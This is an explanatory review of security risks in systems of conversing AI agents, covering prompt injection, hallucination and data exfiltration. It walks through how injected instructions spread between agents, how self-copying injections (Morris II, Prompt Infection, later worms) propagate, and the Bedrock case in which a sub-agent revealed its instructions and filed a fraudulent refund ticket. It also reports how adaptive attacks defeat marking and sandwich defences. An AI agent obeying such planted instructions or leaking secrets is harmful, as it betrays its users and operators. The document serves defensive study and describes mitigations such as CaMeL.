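# Prompt injection, hallucination and data exfiltration in systems of conversing AI agents

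## Conversing agents and the three kinds of attack

An AI agent is a language model that reads messages, uses tools and sends messages to pursue a task. Two or more agents form a multi-agent conversational system when each has its own address and their messages affect one another's behaviour. Such systems already search the web, write software and plan trips. Because each agent acts on what the others write, a problem that enters through one agent can reach the rest. Three such problems are prompt injection (planted instructions that an agent obeys), hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and data exfiltration (private data reaching an outsider).

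### How agents work and exchange messages

A language model continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. To let the model act, software gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a booking form. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

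Another agent can take the place of a tool in that loop. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tools, sending a prompt and getting back a response. The receiving model then reads the response along with its instructions, the user's request and the web pages it has fetched. The software can attach the sender's name, but the model receives the name as more text.

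One way to connect agents is through a shared conversational space, where every agent can read the others' messages in a common channel. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes this space as a collective memory and warns that a single bad input can spread widely through it. Commercial products now work this way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Slack Code, which brings agents from different companies into the channels where a whole team works.

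Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task and delegates the parts to sub-agents. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator typically starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each searches separately and returns a summary of what it finds. The orchestrator then decides whether to search further or write the answer. The sub-agents in that 2025 design could not coordinate with one another, so one sub-agent's findings reached the others only through the orchestrator.

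Agents with different owners can also deal with each other directly, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for doing so. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A standardises four things: a card that gives an agent's identity and abilities, a task with a record of its progress, the messages, and the finished product. Each agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the other, so an agent that receives a surprising answer cannot see how the other agent arrived at it.

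A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *PropGuard* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, draws it as a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it can send to. If *N* agents share a channel, there are *N*(*N* − 1) arrows. If *N* − 1 sub-agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator, there are 2(*N* − 1). Three agents therefore have six arrows in the first arrangement and four in the second, while a thousand agents have 999,000 and 1,998.

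Real systems mix these patterns. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead assigned work, as an orchestrator does, but the agents also claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. Such a database adds routes between agents that the hierarchy does not show, and a note can keep influencing agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped work.

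*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, regardless of how many language models it uses. Three agents that run on the same model therefore qualify. An agent that drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it does not, because it is still a single participant however many steps it takes.

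### A travel-planning system

Gosmar and Dahl built a small travel-planning system with three agents that post to one shared channel. A planner agent plans the itinerary, a research agent looks up facts such as routes and events, and a vendor agent proposes things to book. In the published log, the planner posts a request for a two-day trip to New York with flights under $600 and a hotel near Midtown. The research agent posts that flights usually cost $300 to $700 and that Midtown hotels average $180 to $300 a night. The vendor agent offers a direct flight for $540.

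Nothing in this exchange is secret or dangerous, but each agent depends on the others for facts it has not checked. Now suppose that the planner also holds the traveller's passport number and card details and can make bookings, that the research agent reads public web pages, and that an outside travel company runs the vendor agent. If the planner posts the passport number to the channel, both other agents receive it, whether or not they need it. If the planner were instead an orchestrator with two sub-agents, the vendor agent would see only what the planner sent it.

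### What the three terms mean

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that did not come from its user or its operator (whoever runs the system). It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads while working. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the software hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so.

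This works because a language model does not separate instructions from data. Both are text from which it predicts the next token. A database can keep commands and stored data strictly apart, so programmers have a reliable remedy for SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command. Because a model lacks this separation, David C compares it to a "confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can steer, and thinks a complete remedy for prompt injection may never exist. In the travel system, the injected text could be on a hotel's web page that the research agent opens, or in a message from the vendor agent.

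A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The research agent might post that a museum opens on Mondays when it does not, and the planner might build a day around the visit. Gosmar and Dahl point out that models make such statements as confidently as true ones, which makes the false ones hard to pick out. When an attacker introduces the falsehood so that agents will adopt it, it is a planted claim.

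Data exfiltration occurs when an attacker causes private data to reach a party outside the system that is not entitled to it. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses a broader definition, taken from a US government security standard, of "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", which would also cover accidents. Private data can also spread too far inside a system, as exposure or leakage, without reaching an outsider.

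Injection is a means of getting an agent to do something, hallucination is a defect in a message's content, and exfiltration is an outcome, so a single incident can involve all three. Suppose a hotel's web page carries hidden instructions, and the research agent follows them and tells the channel that guests must register their passport numbers at a certain address. The planner accepts this false claim and sends the number to the attacker.

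Each of the three can also occur alone. An injected instruction may only make the planner buy an overpriced ticket. A model can hallucinate without an attacker. If the travel company behind the vendor agent is dishonest, it can copy private data out of the shared channel without injecting an instruction or making a false statement. A filter that caught every injection would miss that theft. Yang and colleagues say more generally that risk labels "identify consequences, not causes", and that researchers should not infer the harm from the name of the attack.

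In September 2025, Gosmar and Dahl tested all three kinds of attack together by sending 162 artificial attacks into the travel system's channel: 110 prompt injections, 49 attempts at data exfiltration and only 3 hallucination cases. Their November 2026 revision uses 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The attacks include 200 injections, 100 exfiltration attempts and 100 hallucination cases, along with two new categories of 50 cases each, tool abuse (misuse of the tools that agents can call) and identity attacks (posing as a legitimate agent or inventing a false one).

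This grouping is a convenience, and other researchers divide the field differently. *PropGuard* names prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool attacks as its representative families. Yang and colleagues use seven categories, based on the kind of failure that results. Because of these differences, counts of attacks by type seldom match across studies.

### Hard cases

Definitions like these are harder to apply to actual messages. Suppose the research agent notices the hidden text on the hotel's page and warns the others, quoting it. Gosmar and Dahl's revised test deliberately includes messages that quote attacks, and labels them harmless. That label is right about the message's purpose, but injection is defined by what text makes a model do, and the planner can still read the quoted words. If the planner obeyed them, that would be an injection, even though the agent that passed them on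 was reporting a danger.

An agent can also make a false statement without any attack. For example, the research agent might copy a departure time from an outdated timetable. The statement is false, so it counts as a hallucination under the definition used here, even though it had a source. A stricter definition would cover only things the model made up. Gosmar and Dahl's test set includes both factually incorrect and unsupported statements, which fits the broader definition. If an attacker had altered the timetable, the same statement would be a planted claim. The planner could not tell the two apart from the wording and would need the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from.

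Mistakes of this sort are fairly common even without attackers. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents ordinary group tasks, such as sharing a budget or placing a joint food order, with each agent acting for a different simulated user. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people, at rates that varied a good deal with the model and the task. Calling hallucination an "attack family" is therefore a little misleading, though attackers can exploit or provoke it.

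Conversely, an authorised export can look exactly like theft. To issue a ticket, the planner has to send the traveller's name and passport number to the airline. Private data leaves the system, as it does in exfiltration, but the airline is entitled to it. This legitimate case is covered by *information exchange* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, which defines the term as a transfer of data beyond the system's boundary "in order to accomplish a mission or business function". Only the rules about who may receive which data, and for what purpose, distinguish it from exfiltration. If the planner sent the passport number to the wrong hotel by mistake, the hotel would have no right to it, but this would be leakage because no attacker was involved.

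Questions that invite fabrication are the most awkward to classify. Someone might ask the research agent for details of a festival that does not exist, hoping it will invent them. The 2025 test counted three requests for factual claims that a model might fabricate as hallucination attacks. The 2026 revision counts 40 ordinary factual questions as harmless, on the ground that asking a question is not a hallucination, but counts 30 prompts written to induce fabrication as attacks. In both cases, no hallucination exists until a model answers. The 100 "hallucination" cases therefore include 30 attempts to cause a hallucination and 70 statements that already contain one, so a detection rate for all 100 mixes two rather different abilities.

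People can nonetheless apply the labels with fair consistency. Two annotators independently sorted 100 messages from the revised test into its six categories (the five attack types and harmless) and agreed on 92. Most of their disagreements were over whether a message was exfiltration or an identity attack, or whether it was injection or harmless. The sample was small. Its messages were also generated to fit the categories, so real traffic would probably be harder to sort.

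### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends partly on where the attack starts. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions:

- An attacker with control of outside content never touches the system. In the travel example, this is whoever writes the hotel's web page.
- An attacker in the user's position has an ordinary account and types requests like any other traveller, perhaps to obtain another customer's records.
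- An attacker in the position of a participating agent controls one or more of the agents in the conversation.
- An attacker with control of infrastructure holds a shared component, such as the channel, the message router or the monitoring software.

A participating agent can be hostile for two reasons. The dishonest travel company may have built its vendor agent to cheat, or an outsider may have taken over an agent that used to work properly. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) calls both malicious agents, for simplicity. It also allows for several malicious agents that coordinate their responses. For example, a single attacker might write messages from both the vendor agent and the research agent saying that a flight is the last one available, and the planner might take this as independent confirmation.

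Yang and colleagues note that two attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, stored notes or tool permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes attackers by how much they know about the system, how long they keep up the attack, and whether they want private data, altered behaviour or disruption. The survey's list of positions includes outsiders, malicious users and those who tamper with the models, tools or software that a system is built from. It has no obvious place for a hostile agent that is invited into the conversation, so Yang and colleagues' four positions fit conversing agents better.

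### How studies measure attacks and detection

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The goal and the way of counting attempts vary between studies. One study may count a success when an agent repeats an injected instruction, and another only when the system's final answer is wrong or data has left the system. The first will tend to report a higher rate for the same system, so the two rates cannot be compared directly.

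Studies of detection use three other measures. Suppose a monitor reads 100 messages in the travel system's channel, of which 20 are attacks, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

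Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. On a channel with 20 attacks among 10,000 messages, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would still catch 16 attacks but would also flag 998 harmless messages. Its precision would fall to about 1.6%, or roughly one real attack in every 63 alerts. Half of the messages in Gosmar and Dahl's revised test are attacks, so the precision they measured would be much lower on a channel where attacks are rare.

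Their 2025 test contained no harmless messages, so it could measure recall, which was 100%, but not the false-positive rate. A monitor that flagged every message would have scored just as well. High recall also does not guarantee a low attack success rate. The monitor could only observe messages and raise alerts, because the option to isolate an agent was switched off, so an attack it detected could still have succeeded.

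## How an injected instruction passes from one agent to another

For an injected instruction to spread, one agent has to include it in a message and another has to act on that message. Both can happen because a language model cannot reliably tell an instruction from the material it is working on.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

An agent's software labels each part of the text it gives the model as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, or the result of a tool call. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the text, and every part can influence what the model writes next. The model has learned only from training examples that some parts usually deserve more weight than others.

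OpenAI calls this ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy. In an account of its defences, the company describes research towards models that distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, and says robustness to attack is "a hard, open problem". Training makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

A model also cannot ignore every command it finds in a document, because useful documents often contain commands. A hotel might tell guests on its web page to bring a passport and arrive before ten in the evening. The research agent should report this, and the planner should schedule around it. An injected line on the same page, telling guests to email their passport number somewhere, has the same grammatical form. It is an attack because of who wrote it and what they want, and the wording may not reveal either.

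Small changes to the system prompt can also greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had a simple agent summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to change its behaviour. They ran each version 50 times. The attack worked in 90% of runs without any safeguard, in 100% when the system prompt told the agent what not to do, and in 4% when the prompt also gave the agent a specific way to respond. This sensitivity to phrasing suggests that the model does not reliably separate instructions from data.

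Others share David C's doubt that a complete remedy will ever exist. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing for injection, describes a growing view that developers can contain the vulnerability but will probably never eliminate it. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI has said much the same about AI browsers.

### One injection, step by step

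Suppose a traveller asks the travel system for a cheap hotel in New York, and one hotel has hidden an instruction on its web page for any AI system to book its most expensive suite.

1. The research agent opens the page while comparing prices. Its software adds the page's text to the model's input, including the line that a human visitor would not see.
2. The research agent writes its report for the channel. If it leaves the line out, the attack ends there. But it may quote the line, or it may obey it and recommend the suite in its own words.
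3. The planner reads a message from the research agent asking it to book the suite. The message contains no hidden text, and the planner has never seen the web page.
4. The planner makes the booking. The research agent had no booking tool, so the injection could not have achieved this without a second agent.

The instruction now has more authority because it reaches the planner as a request from the research agent, whose findings the planner needs, rather than as a stranger's text on a web page. Some researchers call this change boundary laundering. A filter that scans web pages for hidden text could have caught the original instruction, but it would detect nothing unusual in the research agent's message.

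The attack can fail at each transfer. Suppose that agents work in a line, that each sees only its predecessor's message, and that each passes the instruction on with probability *q*, independently of the others. The instruction then gets through *k* agents with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *q* is 0.8, it gets through two agents 64% of the time and through five only 33% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to a shared channel, where any agent can read the original post even if the others ignored it.

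### Direct, indirect and inter-agent injection

Direct injection comes from the person typing to the system, indirect injection from content such as a web page or an email, and inter-agent injection from another agent's message. The hotel's attack is indirect when it reaches the research agent and inter-agent when it reaches the planner. A hostile vendor agent could write the instruction in its own message, without using a web page.

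Developers can tell an agent to treat web pages as untrusted, but it is harder to make it distrust other agents, since its job is to act on their messages. This is hardest with sub-agents, because the orchestrator's message is their task. ConductAtlas' *Multi-Agent Trust and Prompt Injection Risk*, a summary of one part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, notes that a model working as a sub-agent cannot verify the orchestrator's identity or integrity. It has to apply its safety standards regardless of who seems to be asking.

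Injections also differ in whether they keep spreading after the transfer. The hotel's instruction is a one-off relay, which reaches the agents its author planned for. The planner books the suite and is not instructed to involve anyone else. A self-copying injection also gets each agent to reproduce the injection in its own output, so every new victim becomes a source and the injection can reach agents its author did not know existed.

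The best-known early example is Morris II, a 2024 demonstration in which a self-copying prompt spread between AI email assistants. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on the same danger, describes Morris II's setting as a "toy" one, in which assistants forwarded a poisoned email.

### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) extended self-copying injection to a team of agents that work for one user. The injected text replaces each agent's instructions, gives it a new task that depends on its tools, and gets it to reproduce the whole text. The text also carries a running note to which agents add information. The note lets agents with different abilities cooperate, for instance to steal data that no single agent could both read and send.

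In Lee and Tiwari's main experiment, the agents worked in sequence. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents (a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer) refined the result. The researchers combined 120 user requests with three malicious goals (scams, manipulated content and links to malware) to make 360 cases. They tested data theft separately, using invented personal records. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models that are long out of date.

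They counted a scam, for example, as successful only if the last agent produced the malicious output and kept the injected text hidden from the user. For comparison, they used an ordinary injection that had the first agent pass one instruction to the next agent but included no request to copy it further.

When all agents could read the full message history, self-copying injection succeeded more often than ordinary injection at the three simpler goals. Its success rate was 13.92% higher on GPT-4o and 209% higher, or about three times as high, on GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-copying did better with three agents, but ordinary injection did better with more than three, by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying the text gives agents one more thing to get right in an already complicated task.

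When agents could read only part of the history, self-copying injection succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass it on could stop it from spreading. Ordinary injection rarely spread past two agents. Limiting what each agent can read was therefore a much better defence against ordinary injection than against the self-copying kind.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, although it was better at recognising attacks. Among the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made errors, so it was safer mostly because it was less capable. Lee and Tiwari conclude that stronger models are not inherently safer, because a capable model does more damage once an attack gets through. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but Lee and Tiwari are right that greater capability can offset better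 resistance to attacks.

They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, each town starting with one infected agent. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. If every agent meets one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting all 50 would take at least six turns, compared with about 11 in the simulation.

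This result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Before each conversation, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a language model judged the importance. Part of the infected text influenced this judgement. GPT-4o rated the text's importance at 10 out of 10 with that part and 1.94 without it. Without the inflated rating, the infection died out after about three turns because the agents recalled more important memories instead.

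### What tagging achieved

Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model can distinguish it from the user's words. Used alone, tagging reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. This is not very surprising, because a name shows where a message came from but not whether the model should obey it. The tag also identifies only the last sender, so the hotel's instruction would reach the planner under the research agent's name.

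Combinations did far better. The researchers paired tagging with defences that others had devised for web pages and documents:

| Defence added to tagging | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Puts a special symbol in the text to separate agents' words from the user's | 0% |
| Instruction defence | Tells the model never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
| Sandwich | Places the user's instructions around the earlier agent's reply | 16% |

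A likely explanation is that the tag shows where a message came from and the other defence leads the model to take that origin into account, though the experiment does not establish this.

The zero result calls for caution because marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it, after which 76% succeeded. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones can defeat this type of defence. All these defences also depend on the model responding correctly to a label. Designs such as multi-CaMeL instead use ordinary software to restrict what untrusted text can cause.

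### Self-copying injections since 2024

Researchers have since moved from simulated teams to software that people use. *AgentWorm*, from March 2026, reports self-copying infection across separate autonomous agents in what it calls a production-scale ecosystem. Earlier attacks of this kind stopped once an agent no longer retrieved the poisoned text, but this one persisted.

Two months later, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) described an injection that spread through files that agents save and later reread. It passed between different agent frameworks (the software packages developers use to build agents) three times in a row without a human clicking on anything. The paper also tested whether the injected text could survive realistic summarising and paraphrasing. Summarising is therefore not a dependable filter, though it will remove some injections by accident.

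OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that it had found self-copying injections in its own models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). It found them through its work with GPT-Red, a model that it trains to attack its other models. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the simplest case, in which a user asked an assistant to answer an email that contained hidden text. The text made the assistant reply in Spanish and copy the same text into its reply, where the next agent to read the thread would find it.

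Other cases involved files and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The email and file attacks worked on a model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw these attacks only in training environments with simulated tools, and has no sign of one in a real incident. It now includes self-copying among the goals that GPT-Red pursues when training future models.

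These results show that self-copying injection is possible with fairly recent models and real agent software, but they do not estimate how often it would succeed against a typical deployment.

### A group chat in which injection mostly failed

Qiao and colleagues got a much less dramatic result when they moved from single agents to a group chat. The chat had three ordinary agents and a fourth participant that relayed human input. The other agents treated its messages like those of any other agent. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and took turns for up to ten messages.

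In one test, one of three agents held a secret and was told not to reveal it. Injected messages made it reveal the secret once, and the other two agents did not repeat it. Three further tests measured whether attacks could make the agents break a rule about a banned word, role-play or the use of numbers. The attacks succeeded 0% to 40% of the time, depending on the rule and the wording.

Each test had only three to five runs. An attack that works 45% of the time will still fail five times in a row about once in 20 series, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, five straight failures are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%, and three straight failures with a rate of up to 63%. To show that an attack works less than 5% of the time, the researchers would have needed 59 straight failures.

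Some of their percentages, such as 13.33% and 11.11%, cannot come from three to five runs, so they presumably come from pooling several chats or counting each agent separately. The larger sample adds less evidence than its size suggests, because agents that run on the same model and read the same messages are likely to fail together.

The chat was also a poor test of whether agents pass on injected instructions, because every agent read the injected message directly. If two of them broke a rule, both may have been responding to the attacker and not to each other. In their discussion, Qiao and colleagues write that once one agent broke protocol, others often followed. Their results show only that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on others. The agents shared a model, which would explain this without any spread between them. Simple injections often failed, even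 against a small model, but the experiment does not show that a group conversation protects its members or makes them more vulnerable.

In their tests with the A2A protocol, an orchestrator did relay requests to sub-agents. A request for a sub-agent's secret key failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. When they asked for a file of sensitive settings, the system returned it in two of five trials, and in all five when the request included a false assurance about the contents. That difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least as large in either direction would appear about one time in six if the assurance had no effect.

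In a larger test, the researchers studied how models choose which agents join a conversation. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 flight-booking tasks and a set of A2A cards, the descriptions agents use to advertise themselves, and asked which agent to use. When two copies of a ticketing agent differed mainly in how positive their descriptions were, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. The description need not contain an instruction, so this is not prompt injection, but in the travel system this preference could help a dishonest company get its vendor agent invited.

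### Amazon Bedrock

Attackers can also use an orchestrator to reach agents they can't access directly. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* on Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building and running agents. It used an Amazon sample application in which a supervisor agent (the orchestrator) coordinates three sub-agents for energy forecasts, solar panels and peak electricity demand.

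Bedrock can run such a team with the supervisor handling every request, or with a lightweight router that sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent and complicated ones to the supervisor. The attacker in this study was an ordinary user with access to the chat window. Unit 42 first worked out which arrangement was in use, then got the supervisor to describe its sub-agents, and finally had the supervisor or router deliver instructions to a chosen sub-agent.

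The supervisor had standing instructions not to disclose information about its tools and agents, but it described the sub-agents in general terms that revealed what each one did. Sub-agents then paraphrased their own instructions and listed their tools and the inputs each tool required. In the most serious case, the solar panel agent created a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits. The agent's log contained the call to the ticket tool with the attacker's content.

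Unit 42 ran these attacks with Bedrock's main protections switched off, on agents that used Amazon's Nova Premier model and unmodified default prompts. Bedrock's built-in Guardrail against prompt attacks, a filter that works independently of the agents' prompts, stopped every demonstrated attack when the researchers turned it on. Amazon's security team and Unit 42 also confirmed that Bedrock's pre-processing stage, which checks a request before any agent handles it, blocks the attacks when properly configured. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

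The study gives worked examples but no success rates, so it shows that these attacks can work on an unprotected application, but not how often they do. The Guardrail result is similarly limited because Unit 42 doesn't describe any attacks designed to get past it. Still, the Guardrail can stop known attacks only if developers turn it on. Unit 42 also recommends giving each agent a narrow task and only the tools it needs, and having the tools check their inputs. Such a check might have rejected the refund even though the agent had accepted the instruction.

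### How well current models resist injection

Newer models resist injection much better than those in Lee and Tiwari's experiments. Laboratories now publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several come from benchmarks by the security company Gray Swan. The news sites The Decoder and VentureBeat have reported results for Anthropic's Claude models. For OpenAI's models, the figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. In browser tests, The Decoder reports, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Other tests still leave attackers some success:

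| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan, general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
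| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Same test as Opus 4.8 | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection evaluation | 2.87% | Cross |

Most of these rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tests differ. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared because they faced the same test. Cross takes the GPT-6 Sol figure second-hand, from a research blog's reading of OpenAI's system card.

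The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced to 57.1%.

Direct injection is now nearly solved on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and GPT-6 Sol on 0.01%, far less than on indirect ones, probably because the instruction hierarchy makes it clear whom to obey when a user contradicts the operator. Documents are harder to handle because the agent has to use their contents without obeying instructions in them.

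Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt on Opus 4.5, 10 attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly against some targets and keep failing against others. A low average rate for single attempts therefore understates the risk to an operator whose system is one of the weak targets.

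Adaptive attackers generally do better than fixed benchmarks suggest. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that their trained attacker reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human testers do. OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6, which may account for part of that model's resistance. Results also depend on the task. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but agents increasingly do long tasks with many documents.

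In systems of conversing agents, these figures mostly apply to the point where an injected instruction first enters the system. OpenAI defines an indirect attack in its tests as one that reaches the model through a tool. That covers the research agent when it opens the hotel's page, and it would cover an orchestrator that receives a sub-agent's reply as a tool result. It does not cover a sub-agent that receives the instruction as its assignment from a compromised orchestrator. In that case, the instruction hierarchy may help the attacker, because the sub-agent has learned to obey the orchestrator.

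## Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

Marking or filtering untrusted text, or training a model to rank its sources, makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions but doesn't rule an attack out. Designs that separate instructions from data in ordinary software, outside the model, can rule out some attacks. However, agents complete fewer tasks under these designs than with the other defences, and the designs need extra rules when agents exchange messages.

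### Marking, filtering and training

Marking includes the tags and symbols that Lee and Tiwari tested. A filter uses a second model to find and remove instructions before the main model reads the text. Developers can add marking or a filter to an existing system without rebuilding it, but an injection can mislead the filter as well as the main model.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences that work in or on the model. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% of the time against marking and against sandwiching.

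Training changes the model itself. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) exactly defines OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, followed by the developer, the user and tool results. At each step down the ranking, the model keeps only the remaining responses that the next instruction allows. If that would leave none, the model ignores that instruction and keeps the responses it had.

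The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacker model kept revising its messages to break the rule. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The testers broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. They averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model, and 0.4% of those attempts succeeded.

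Training also relies on correct source labels. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software can pass delegated text to a sub-agent as a user message, so even a model that ranks its sources perfectly can't see where the text came from.

### Two models instead of one

Developers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of each database command before inserting the user's data, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues want software around the model to enforce a similar separation between instructions and data for agents.

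Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to do this with two models. The privileged model can use tools but reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. Suppose a traveller asks for a summary of a hotel's web page:

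1. The privileged model reads the request and asks for the page.
2. The controller fetches the page and stores it as a variable. It tells the privileged model the variable's name and nothing about the contents.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable.
4. The quarantined model reads the page, including any hidden instruction, and writes a summary. The controller stores this as a second variable.
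5. The privileged model asks the controller to show the second variable to the traveller.

A hidden instruction can spoil the summary, but it can't make the system book a suite, because the model that can book never reads it. The one exception to this rule is when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list, such as "available" or "full". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

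Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request. He warned against chaining models, since the output of a model that has processed an injection may pass the injection to the next one.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a further weakness. Suppose the traveller asks the system to email an arrival time to the hotel, using the address on the hotel's web page. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and then send the email. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the page, and hidden text there can make it return a different one. The system then follows the steps the traveller wanted but sends the message to the attacker.

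Their 2025 system, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), addresses this by tracking data as well as actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the system has fetched anything. For the hotel email, the program would look roughly like this:

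```
page = fetch_page(hotel)
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", page)
send_email(to=address, body=arrival_time)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. Because `address` came from the untrusted page, it is untrusted too. The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. If the policy lets `send_email` use only trusted recipients, the interpreter stops at the third line and prompts the traveller to approve the address.

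The fixed program protects the control flow, and the policies protect the data. Protecting the data depends on someone writing good policies and on users reading the approval requests. The CaMeL paper warns of "user fatigue", where people who see too many requests approve everything.

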